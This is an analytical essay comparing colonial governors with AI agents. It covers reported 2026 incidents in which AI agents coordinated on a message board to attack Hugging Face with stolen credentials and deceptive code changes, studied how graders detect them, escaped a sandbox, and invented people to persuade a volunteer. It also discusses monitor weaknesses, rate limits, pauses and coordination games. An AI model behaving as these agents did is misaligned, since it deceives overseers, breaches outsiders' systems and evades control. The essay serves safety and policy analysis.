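METR faced this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. It relied on analysis agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. These analysis agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another analysis agent to check the account, that agent suggested it might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

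Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that they did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. METR thinks a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. But nobody could have read all the material in the time available, so the alternative to a flawed AI investigation was a much smaller human one.

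Using a model from another company might reduce the shared blind spots, though Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models favour others from the same maker. An overseer can also test an auditor on transcripts where she already knows the answer. This measures ordinary mistakes well, but a model that recognised the test could still behave differently on real work. Bengio and colleagues warn that as developers hand more oversight to AI, people may struggle to verify it.

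The monitor also depends on trustworthy records. Rein argues that companies should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as their most important security tools. So far, agents have been fairly bad at hiding what they did, which has made the recent incidents much easier to notice. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July 2026, before improvements then under way were complete.

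### Slowing the agent down

Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months. An overseer who cannot keep up can also slow the agent down.

A *rate limit* caps the number of actions in a given time. Suppose an agent takes 160 actions an hour and its overseer needs two and a half hours to stop it. It can take 400 actions in that time, or 50 if she limits it to 20 an hour. But a task of 1,600 actions now takes 80 hours instead of 10. Whether this is worthwhile depends on:

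chance that a run goes wrong × harm avoided > hours of delay × cost per hour

If one run in 1,000 goes wrong and each bad action costs $100, the limit saves an average of $35 per run, so it is worth having only if each hour of delay costs less than 50 cents. If one run in ten goes wrong, the limit saves an average of $3,500 per run and is worth having if each hour of delay costs up to $50. A general rate limit therefore suits an experimental agent much better than one with a long record of safe work.

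The overseer can usually get most of the benefit with less delay by slowing only the actions that matter. Perhaps 16 of the 1,600 actions send, delete or publish something. Holding each of them for half an hour adds at most eight hours, and less if the agent can do other work while it waits. But she has to be able to respond within that half hour, or the wait only postpones the harm.

The limit also has to cover all the agents together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 25 recorded actions each, so a limit of 20 an hour for each agent would have done almost nothing to slow the attack. A limit of 20 an hour for the whole group would have slowed it to about an eighth of its pace.

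Companies can also slow the development of new models. The blog thezvi reports that OpenAI paused the training of its Astra model for two weeks. It also quotes Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, saying its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold while smaller ones helped to test safeguards. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a developer that stopped all progress for two weeks would fall about 8% behind on that measure. Pausing a single model would set the developer back less, since work on others can continue.

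A pause's usefulness depends on what people learn during it. OpenAI's pause in early July 2026 let staff repair the holes they had found, but the agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. A longer pause might have helped, but only if somebody had used it to read the agents' messages to one another.

In a *staged run*, each stage must be checked before the next begins. Suppose a training run of 100 days has a 50% chance of developing a serious fault, which is equally likely to begin on any day. If engineers check only at the end, they have to repeat an average of 50 days' training when there is a fault. If they check after each of five equal stages, they have to repeat an average of only 10. The four extra checks take a day each and save an expected 20 days. If the chance of a fault were 5%, the checks would save an expected two days, less than the four they take.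 They might still be worth making, because a faulty model can also harm outsiders before the run ends.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, similarly argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The ideal is a *safety case*, a full argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power. Requiring these documents is better than a pause of fixed length, which ends whether or not anyone has found the fault. But unless someone outside the company can reject the documents, the people who want the run to continue will also decide whether the evidence is good enough.

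## Can one side restrain its agents while rivals do not?

A company that pauses a training run for a safety review gives its competitors time to catch up. The trading companies in India had a similar worry about restraining their governors. In 1754 the French East India Company recalled its most successful conqueror and made peace with the English company. Less than seven years later, the British captured the French company's Indian headquarters.

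### Dupleix and the war for the Carnatic

Joseph François Dupleix became governor of Pondicherry, the main French settlement in southern India, in 1742. His directors hoped to keep India out of any war in Europe. *The French in India under Dupleix* recounts that in 1743 they obtained orders holding back the governor of Mauritius, who was preparing to attack English ships and settlements. When war began the next year, Dupleix proposed that the French and English companies stay neutral, according to *Dupleix, Joseph François*, but the proposal failed. A British squadron reached Pondicherry in 1745, before the fortifications were finished or the French fleet was ready. The French captured Madras in 1746 but returned it under the peace treaty in exchange for Louisbourg, a fortress in North America.

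After the peace, both companies had expensive armies, and neither dared to disband first. They could not fight each other while their governments were at peace, so they lent their troops to Indian princes. The English did this first, when they tried to restore a deposed raja in Tanjore.

Dupleix followed on a much larger scale. He backed Chanda Sahib's claim to the Carnatic, the province around Pondicherry and Madras, and Muzaffar Jang's claim to Hyderabad, the larger state that nominally ruled it. In 1749 their combined forces killed the ruling Nawab of the Carnatic. The victors granted land to the French company and made separate grants to Dupleix and his wife.

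The English company backed rival claimants. By 1751 its candidate in the Carnatic, Muhammad Ali, held little more than the fortress of Trichinopoly. Robert Clive, a young officer, seized the provincial capital, Arcot, which drew away part of the army besieging Trichinopoly. The English relieved the fortress in 1752, and Muhammad Ali's Maratha allies murdered Chanda Sahib. The French did better at Hyderabad, where their officer Charles de Bussy put his chosen ruler on the throne.

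### The recall and the treaty

The French company had come out of the previous war deep in debt, and for years its directors had hidden this by paying dividends it could not afford. Dupleix warned them that trade alone would never cover the company's expenses in India. He argued that the company needed taxes, and therefore subjects to pay them.

The directors doubted that an empire would pay for itself. The title of Shovlin's *‘No more victories! No more conquests!’* comes from instructions that the French company's royal commissioner sent to Dupleix in 1752. The commissioner wanted merchandise and a better dividend. But military costs kept rising, both companies' shares fell, and shareholders revolted.

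The companies began talks in Europe in June 1753. The French proposed that both give up acquiring territory and tax revenue, and that everything east of the Cape of Good Hope stay neutral in future wars. Alexander Hume, who led the talks for the English company, also wanted no conquests from the French. Yet the talks dragged on for nearly two years because neither side trusted the other or wanted to give up what it had already won.

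Meanwhile Paris sent Charles Godeheu to replace Dupleix, with orders to arrest him if necessary. Dupleix sailed for France on 12 October 1754. He had spent his own fortune on his policy, and the company refused to repay him.

Godeheu soon signed a provisional treaty with the governor of Madras, under which both companies would stay out of the princes' quarrels and hold roughly equal territory on the coast. Muhammad Ali, the English candidate, remained Nawab of the Carnatic, so the French had already conceded the main thing they had been fighting over. But French restraint was only partial, because Godeheu left Bussy at Hyderabad.

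The treaty still needed approval in Europe and never got it, because fighting between British and French forces in North America grew into the Seven Years' War. In 1756 the Nawab of Bengal captured Calcutta. Madras sent Clive with an army to retake it, and in 1757 he defeated the Nawab at Plassey. A new French commander, the Comte de Lally, arrived in 1758, called Bussy away from Hyderabad and failed to take Madras. He surrendered Pondicherry in January 1761.

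### Did Paris throw away an empire?

Admirers of Dupleix blame his recall. *Joseph Francois Dupleix*, a short biography, describes what survived of his work as "ruined at a blow". EBSCO's account gives more weight to France's failure to send him money and support. If Madras had still been fighting Dupleix in 1756, it might not have spared an army for Bengal.

*The French in India under Dupleix* argues that his plan was unsound from the start, because France could not protect the sea route to India. The exchange of Madras for Louisbourg should also have warned him that ministers would trade away a local conquest whenever that served their interests elsewhere. Shovlin adds that the directors' fears about cost were reasonable, since even the victorious English company needed rescuing in 1773 and 1783.

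The second view is more convincing. By 1754 Dupleix had been fighting for five years, his candidate in the Carnatic was dead, and his company could not pay for the war. Leaving him in place would not have given France a stronger navy. The recall may have hastened the defeat, but he probably could not have prevented it.

### A game of restraint

Dupleix later argued that he could not have stayed neutral, because if the French had refused to help the princes, the English would have helped them and come to dominate the south. A small game shows why this argument is hard to dismiss.

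Suppose Paris and London each decide whether to restrain their agents or let them run. The first number in each cell is Paris's yearly profit and the second is London's, in units of £100,000. The figures are invented.

| | London restrains | London lets them run |
|---|---|---|
| **Paris restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Paris lets them run** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If London restrains its agents, Paris earns 4 by letting its own run and 3 by restraining them. If London lets its agents run, Paris earns 1 by doing the same and 0 by restraining its own. Paris therefore does better by letting its agents run whatever London does, and the same is true for London. Both end up with 1, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained their agents. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to AI companies.

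Repetition can change the result. Suppose each side holds back as long as the other does, but stops for good once it learns of a breach. A side that breaks the agreement earns 4 a year until its rival finds out and responds, and 1 a year after that. Let *d* be what a pound of next year's profit is worth today, and *k* the number of years before the response. Keeping the agreement pays if:

3 > 4 × (1 − *d*^*k*) + 1 × *d*^*k*

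which simplifies to *d*^*k* > 1/3.

If the response takes a year and a half, *d* has to be above about 0.48. A company that values next year's profit at 70% of this year's would keep the agreement. But if it also expects a 50% chance that war will wipe out next year's trade, *d* falls to 0.35 and it does better by breaking the agreement now. The two companies were close to this position in 1755.

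*Verification*, a way of checking what the other side is doing, helps by shortening *k*. If London could respond within a month, Paris would keep the agreement even with *d* at 0.35. But the whole argument depends on the injured side still being able to retaliate effectively, so it fails if a short burst of cheating wins the contest for good.

An agreed limit makes a breach easier to recognise, and a penalty can remove the temptation to commit one. If an outside authority fined each side 2 for letting its agents run, Paris would earn 2 instead of 4 from doing so when London held back, and −1 instead of 1 when London did not. Restraint would then be the better choice in both cases. Any fine above 1 would be enough, if somebody could detect the breach and collect the fine.

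The same subtraction applies if unruly agents cost their own principal 2, through wars it has to pay for or damage it has to repair. The principal should then restrain them even if its rival never does. The French directors had come to see Dupleix roughly this way.

### AI firms that held back

OpenAI held back several times in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some of its most advanced training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to do the same. Because of its safety monitoring, OpenAI needs about 1,200 chips for work that would otherwise take 1,000.

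In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

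Such delays are expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Willison quotes, points out that companies earn back much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it. If that period lasts four months and competitors keep to their schedule, a one-month delay uses up about a quarter of that time.

But releasing a model that ignores its instructions is expensive too, and OpenAI is not the only company with this problem. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during security tests. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes an agent in a British government test that invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code.

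Most of this damage fell on outsiders. In the game, a company's profit falls only by the part of the damage it pays for, so an AI company has less reason to restrain its agents than if it paid for all of the harm. Restraint will therefore be profitable on its own more often when customers would refuse to use an unrestrained model than when the model would harm strangers.

The September decisions show that a company can hold back one faulty model for a few weeks without serious harm to itself. Giving up a lead for a year would be a much harder test, and no leading company has tried it.

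### A letter asking for the means to slow down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A few days later, Willison put the number of signatures at 1,324.

The signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across all the leading companies, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they were especially worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand them. Experts told her that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals,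 so the companies wanted someone neutral to check that all of them were slowing.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections. Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competition, thought them naive about China, and asked why they needed Washington's help to stop work they could stop themselves. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and starting one. That distinction makes sense in the game, because a company that would gladly accept mutual restraint still has no reason to go first, but it also let people sign the letter without giving anything up.

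In September Amodei went further and called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic then published three measurements of its own work: how much AI research its AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect these figures to change if companies coordinated on pace, in effect offering to slow down if the others did.

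### What should a shared limit measure?

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies promise not to cross common limits until they understand their models better and have better tools to monitor them. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's version of the measure, while the company's latest models score below 0.8.

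Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Without these details, the proposal does not yet provide the verification or penalty that would change the game.

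Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. Companies measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns during that stage.

Figures that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article show that a limit on loss could stop a less capable model and allow a more capable one. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities. Its o3 model had a worse loss, about 0.902, but scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan also warns that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement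 learning, which may be riskier.

Different companies' perplexity scores are also hard to compare, because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into pieces (O'Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). An outside body could reduce this problem by scoring every model per character on the same secret text. These scores would still not capture what models learn from reinforcement learning, so a workable limit would also need a test of finished models.

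### What could a rival check?

Several companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported a second agreement on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed, it said, to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have a common standard.

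Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the companies. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

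A rival can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or delayed a release, but not whether it has withheld an incident alert. A rival also cannot tell from outside whether a company has paused training, because the same chips could be running another model or serving customers.

Computing power is a more promising thing to check, because training a leading model takes large data centres full of specialised chips. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (reported in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But outsiders can see a data centre more easily than what runs inside it. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains. If algorithms became three times as efficient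 each year, a company under a fixed cap on computing could do nine times as much after two years.

The most useful evidence is also the hardest to share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave investigators extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed from the published report most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the omissions mattered. A rival would have to trust METR's judgment, which is probably the best arrangement available when the evidence is a trade secret. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, which would help more if its rivals did the same.

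### Pretext and displacement

Torreggiani and colleagues argue that fear of losing a competitive advantage does not justify adopting AI faster than people can control it. They compare this reasoning with that of steam-age industrialists, who claimed that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete while boilers went on exploding into the early 1900s. A company can also exaggerate the danger from its rivals. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival can stop for two months and still be four months ahead. Stopping may lose it a lot of revenue, but that is a different objection from losing the race. Altman himself has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

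The opposing argument is that restraint by one company or country only moves the frontier elsewhere. Amodei worries about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than American companies have, and many people expect a pause in the United States to benefit China. The Indian case gives this argument some support, since French restraint did not stop the English company's agents from conquering Bengal.

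This argument applies better to slowing the development of new models than to controlling the agents a company already runs. A Chinese company may well build the next powerful model if OpenAI does not, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own. OpenAI could have prevented that attack by stopping its evaluation in June, whatever anyone else was building.

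## Where does the comparison between colonial agents and AI agents break down?

AI agents run on machines that their overseer owns or rents, which explains most of the ways they are easier to oversee than colonial agents were. OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation in July 2026 with a few commands, while the Directors of the East India Company had no such way to stop a governor.

### What an AI company can do that London could not

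A company can stop an AI agent in the middle of a task, whereas a recalled colonial governor kept governing until London's letter arrived. During the attack on Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including every coordinator that METR had identified, and the attack mostly died down. METR doesn't know why they stopped, and nobody seems to have planned it.

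Stopping agents doesn't erase what they have written, though. A week later, newer agents inside OpenAI's systems used an idea the earlier group had been developing. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the newer agents might have found it in the old messages, but this was a guess.

A company can also run a model many times from the same starting point and change one thing. Historians cannot rerun 1798 without the French volunteers to see whether Wellesley would have attacked Mysore anyway. Most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat in July 2026 had an impossible task that was about hacking. To find out whether the impossibility or the subject mattered more, researchers could give some agents an impossible biology task and others a solvable hacking task, then count how many break out.

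METR could not run this experiment because OpenAI had shut down the main model, even for its own researchers. Cotra thinks the impossibility mattered more, partly because OpenAI had reported a similar breakout during a biology task with a missing tool. Shutting down the model was sensible, but experiments on a sealed copy might have settled the question.

Developers can also test AI agents beforehand, whereas the Company could train its clerks but could not rehearse a war. This advantage is smaller than it looks, because the agents did real damage during ExploitGym, which was a test.

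Researchers can search AI agents' logs for cases where an agent considered alerting a human but didn't. No colonial archive allows this, so nobody will ever know how many clerks in Calcutta thought of warning London about Wellesley and decided against it. METR searched about 1,200 transcripts and found roughly half a dozen agents that had considered telling a human, none of which did. One reasoned that it had no user to notify, although by then the agents had internet access and could have sent an email.

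There is also no ocean in the way, so the company decides how long an agent runs unwatched. Suppose a check costs $50, a fault has a 0.1% chance of starting in any hour, and it does $1,000 of harm an hour until the next check finds it. The cheapest interval is:

hours between checks = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (chance of a fault per hour × harm per hour))

The cheapest interval here is √(100 ÷ 1), or 10 hours. London could not have chosen an interval that short at any price. But if the company pays for only a hundredth of the harm, the interval that is cheapest for it rises to 100 hours. A long delay in overseeing AI agents can therefore be a business decision, and outsiders may bear most of the harm.

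### What makes AI agents harder to oversee

Copies of one AI model are much more alike than colonial governors were. Wellesley went to war where Shore had stayed out, so people could infer little about a governor from his predecessor's recklessness.

If each of 1,000 governors has an independent 1% chance of starting an illegal war, London should expect about ten wars. If 1,000 identical copies of an AI agent face the same situation and all make the same choice, there is a 99% chance of no wars and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average is the same, but 1,000 wars would overwhelm an overseer who could cope with ten.

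When agents think alike, it is also less likely that any of them will report a plot. If each of 700 people in a plot had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 99.9%, but if all 700 thought alike, it would be only 1%. Patel compares the agents in the July attack to "one guy", and METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack took part in it.

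The agents were not perfectly alike. One proposed politely emailing researchers to ask for access to their private data. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first dropped the idea. People in a group can also behave alike, as the Dutch company's private traders did, from the Governor-General down.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Models from the same developer agreed substantially more often, but so did more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations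 probably overstate how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction.

AI agents can also share a discovery much faster than colonial agents could. In 1776, news from the Maratha capital took about a month just to reach Calcutta. Early on 11 July, one AI agent found a weakness at Hugging Face. After another had confirmed it and posted the method, hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to use it, and by that afternoon most of the board's traffic was about the attack.

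Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that an AI agent has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. An earlier version, *Agents Aren't Agents*, adds future income and personal relationships to the list of things that keep human agents honest. But an AI agent also lacks the private interests of colonial agents, such as finding posts for nephews or buying a country estate. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that a program made to care about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

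In July, some agents even put the group ahead of their own tasks. Coordinators had recruiters look for agents that had nearly used up their computing budget and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin their own runs. Like a Company servant about to sail home, these agents had little left to lose. But the servant usually took risks at that point for his own profit, whereas the agents took them to get information for the group.

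### Reading an agent's aims

The Directors could usually guess what a governor wanted, because they wanted money and advancement themselves. Investigators had much more trouble guessing what the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted. The agents spent days on the attack mainly to learn how the grader might catch them. Stealing the answers to their tasks was the more obvious motive, but they had found a way to work out the answers within hours of setting up the message board.

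The written reasoning eventually showed this, so an AI agent's aims can be harder to guess than a governor's but easier to check afterwards. Checking them works only as long as the reasoning continues to reflect them accurately.

An AI agent can fail without having a hidden aim. Kolt argues that the trouble with human agents is typically motivation, while with AI agents it is often competence, as when a customer service agent meets an unfamiliar question and gets the company's policy wrong. Better incentives don't help an agent that cannot do the job. An outsider can also get an AI agent to act against its owner without offering a bribe. Cheong and colleagues describe tests in which agents disclosed 124 emails containing private data such as bank details and medical records, after someone who was not their owner said the request was urgent.

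They also argue that an AI agent has no single principal, because the model's trainer, its host, the application's developer and the user all steer it. This is a smaller difference than they suggest, since a governor answered to the Directors, the Board of Control and Parliament, and played them off against one another. The trainer's power to shape how the agent reasons is new, because London could choose Wellesley but could not change what tempted him.

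### Distance or comprehension?

The problem in overseeing colonial agents was arguably distance, whereas with AI agents it is comprehension. Krishnan (2022) anticipated this idea in *Some things to learn from the British East India Company's growth*, concluding from the Company's history that "we confuse communication latency with analysis speed", where latency is the time a message takes to arrive.

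Krishnan was writing about running companies, not AI. He argues that a boss who sees the same information at the same time as her subordinates is tempted to overrule them. But seeing it sooner doesn't mean she understands it, and the people at head office can absorb only so much. The Company had to leave decisions to people on the spot and judge them afterwards. Krishnan thinks this can work well when those people are good, though he concedes that punishment cannot repair everything.

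METR's investigation supports the comprehension half of the contrast. The data had no distance to travel, but the investigators still needed several visits to understand it. When they arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, they expected to find perhaps three models involved. They learned only on their second visit that their transcripts covered about 30% of the agents on the message board. Until their third, on 15 and 16 August, they could not tell whether the agents' talk of vetoes and assignments organised real work or was a kind of play-acting.

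That was almost five weeks after the attack ended, about as long as a letter from Bombay took to reach London in the late 1850s. The investigators spent only six days on the premises, so part of the five weeks was spent waiting for access and better data. Still, having the full record of an event clearly doesn't mean knowing what happened.

The colonial half of the contrast is weaker, because the time messages took to travel was only part of the problem. When the Company's letters went by sail, more than half of its review cycle was spent in offices, and Parliament redesigned the government of Bengal without knowing whether the Company was solvent. In 1881, ministers had a direct cable but still didn't know how long a rider would take to reach Paul Kruger. Comprehension is likewise only part of the AI problem. One team at OpenAI saw the agents' message board in May, but the leaders who needed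 to know about it still hadn't heard in July.

A colonial letter delayed by a storm still arrived, but someone who misreads an AI agent's log may never discover the mistake. Distance also became less of a problem as the voyage to India got shorter over the nineteenth century, while AI agents' records are likely to get longer and harder to follow as the agents improve.

### The governors nobody writes about

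Among the Governors-General of this period, Wellesley and Hastings are far better known than Sir John Shore, who followed his orders and stayed out of a war.

Suppose 10 of 100 governors defy London, and historians write about 9 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Someone who read their books would think that half of all governors defied London, when only a tenth did.

Reports about AI have the same bias. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within its scope. If half of all cases got through each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database. The filters are likely to let through sudden, dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer, but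 not the harm done by a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

The number of press reports attached to a case is no better guide. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific volunteer often submits many of the reports on a case in the AI Incident Database, a widely used public collection. One such volunteer stopped searching after finding nothing new in the articles or running out of time.

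The bias can make misconduct look more common or rarer than it is. Dramatic cases get more attention than the millions of runs in which an agent did its job, but many bad runs never become public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected users' reports of deceptive behaviour from the social network X. It concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, and that nobody can say by how much without the developers' internal records. Patel points out that the July attack became public because the agents hit another company. Techdirt describes another case, in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

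This bias would be easier to correct for AI than for empires. A developer has a record of nearly every run, so it could publish the results of a random sample, including the dull ones. Historians could also sample the Company's 1,112 volumes of correspondence with India, but they would find only what officials chose to write down.

### When the agent obeys

So far, a good outcome has meant that the agent did what the principal wanted. Such outcomes often did not help the people the Company and the Crown ruled.

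In 1874 Sir Richard Temple, a senior official in Bengal, spent heavily on relief during a famine, and very few people died. Critics thought he had overreacted. In April 1876 a speaker in the Commons accepted that there had been a famine but said people had held "an exaggerated idea" of its extent, according to Hansard.

When a much larger famine struck southern and western India, the Viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple to manage the response. In January 1877 Temple cut a man's pay for a full day's hard labour in the relief camps to a pound of grain and one anna, a small coin. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, he justified this by arguing that generous pay might make people dependent. Several officials objected, but Lytton backed him. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1876 to 1878 range from about six million to ten million.

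Temple's superiors had less reason to complain about him in 1877 than in 1874. By 1877 London could reach India by cable within a day, so slow oversight does not explain the 1877 policy. Faster control helps the governed only if the principal wants something better for them than the agent does. The historian William Dalrymple, in a book reviewed for the Lowy Institute, calls the British conquest of India "the supreme act of corporate violence", a judgment that doesn't depend on which wars London had approved.

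AI agents also affect people who never gave them instructions, such as a shopper overcharged by a pricing program. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about making agents do what their users want, but too little about the outsiders those agents deal with. An agent that obeyed its user completely would help that user commit fraud. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that protecting such outsiders is a major and often overlooked purpose of agency law.

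The parallel is limited because Hugging Face had its own logs, could shut the agents out and can go to court, while a labourer in one of Temple's camps could do almost nothing. A data breach is also a trivial harm compared with a famine. The comparison is still useful because it shows that any test of oversight should cover what happened to outsiders as well as whether the agent obeyed.

### Can software be a disloyal servant?

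Some critics reject the comparison entirely because software, unlike a servant, has no motives. After Patel retold the July attack as a history of rising and falling civilisations, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini said the agents had no evil intent and were solving the kind of problem their developers had trained them on. Both comments appear in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026). A critic in Fortune (2026) said the agents in a similar incident at Anthropic were just doing what people had told them to do.

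*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes research on AI *scheming*, in which a model supposedly pursues hidden goals, by comparing it with earlier attempts to show that apes could learn language. It recommends that AI researchers rely less on anecdotes, use proper control conditions, and avoid words like "wants" unless the evidence supports them.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research answers that it is extremely hard to describe the July attack without such words. Cotra goes further and says it would be silly not to speak of goals, because developers first train these models to imitate human writing and then to pursue goals. The agents also made plans too long and too specific for training to have rewarded them directly, which fits badly with Seth's picture of water on a slope.

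The argument about delay doesn't depend on settling this dispute. Suppose a cellar pump sticks, the water takes six hours to ruin the stores, and the owner checks once a day. The review cycle is longer than the reversal window, so the owner may find the fault too late, even though the pump has no motives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same kind of argument about much larger dangers, which it argues require neither consciousness nor hostility. The danger depends on what a system can do, what people allow it to do, and whether anyone can intervene in time.

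Some parts of the comparison, such as deterrence and false reporting, depend on how an agent responds to the consequences it expects. Researchers can test for this without settling what the agent feels. They can tell one group of agents that someone will check the logs, tell another group that nobody will, and compare how many in each group tamper with the logs. *Lessons from a Chimp* asks for this sort of control.

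The critics are right that the comparison can misplace blame. Calling an AI agent a disloyal servant makes it sound guilty, when people chose its training, its permissions and how long to leave it unsupervised. Company servants signed contracts, drew salaries and could refuse an order, so it made sense to hold them responsible as well as their employers. An AI agent has done nothing that would justify sharing the blame with it, and its developer should not be blamed less because people describe the software as a rogue.
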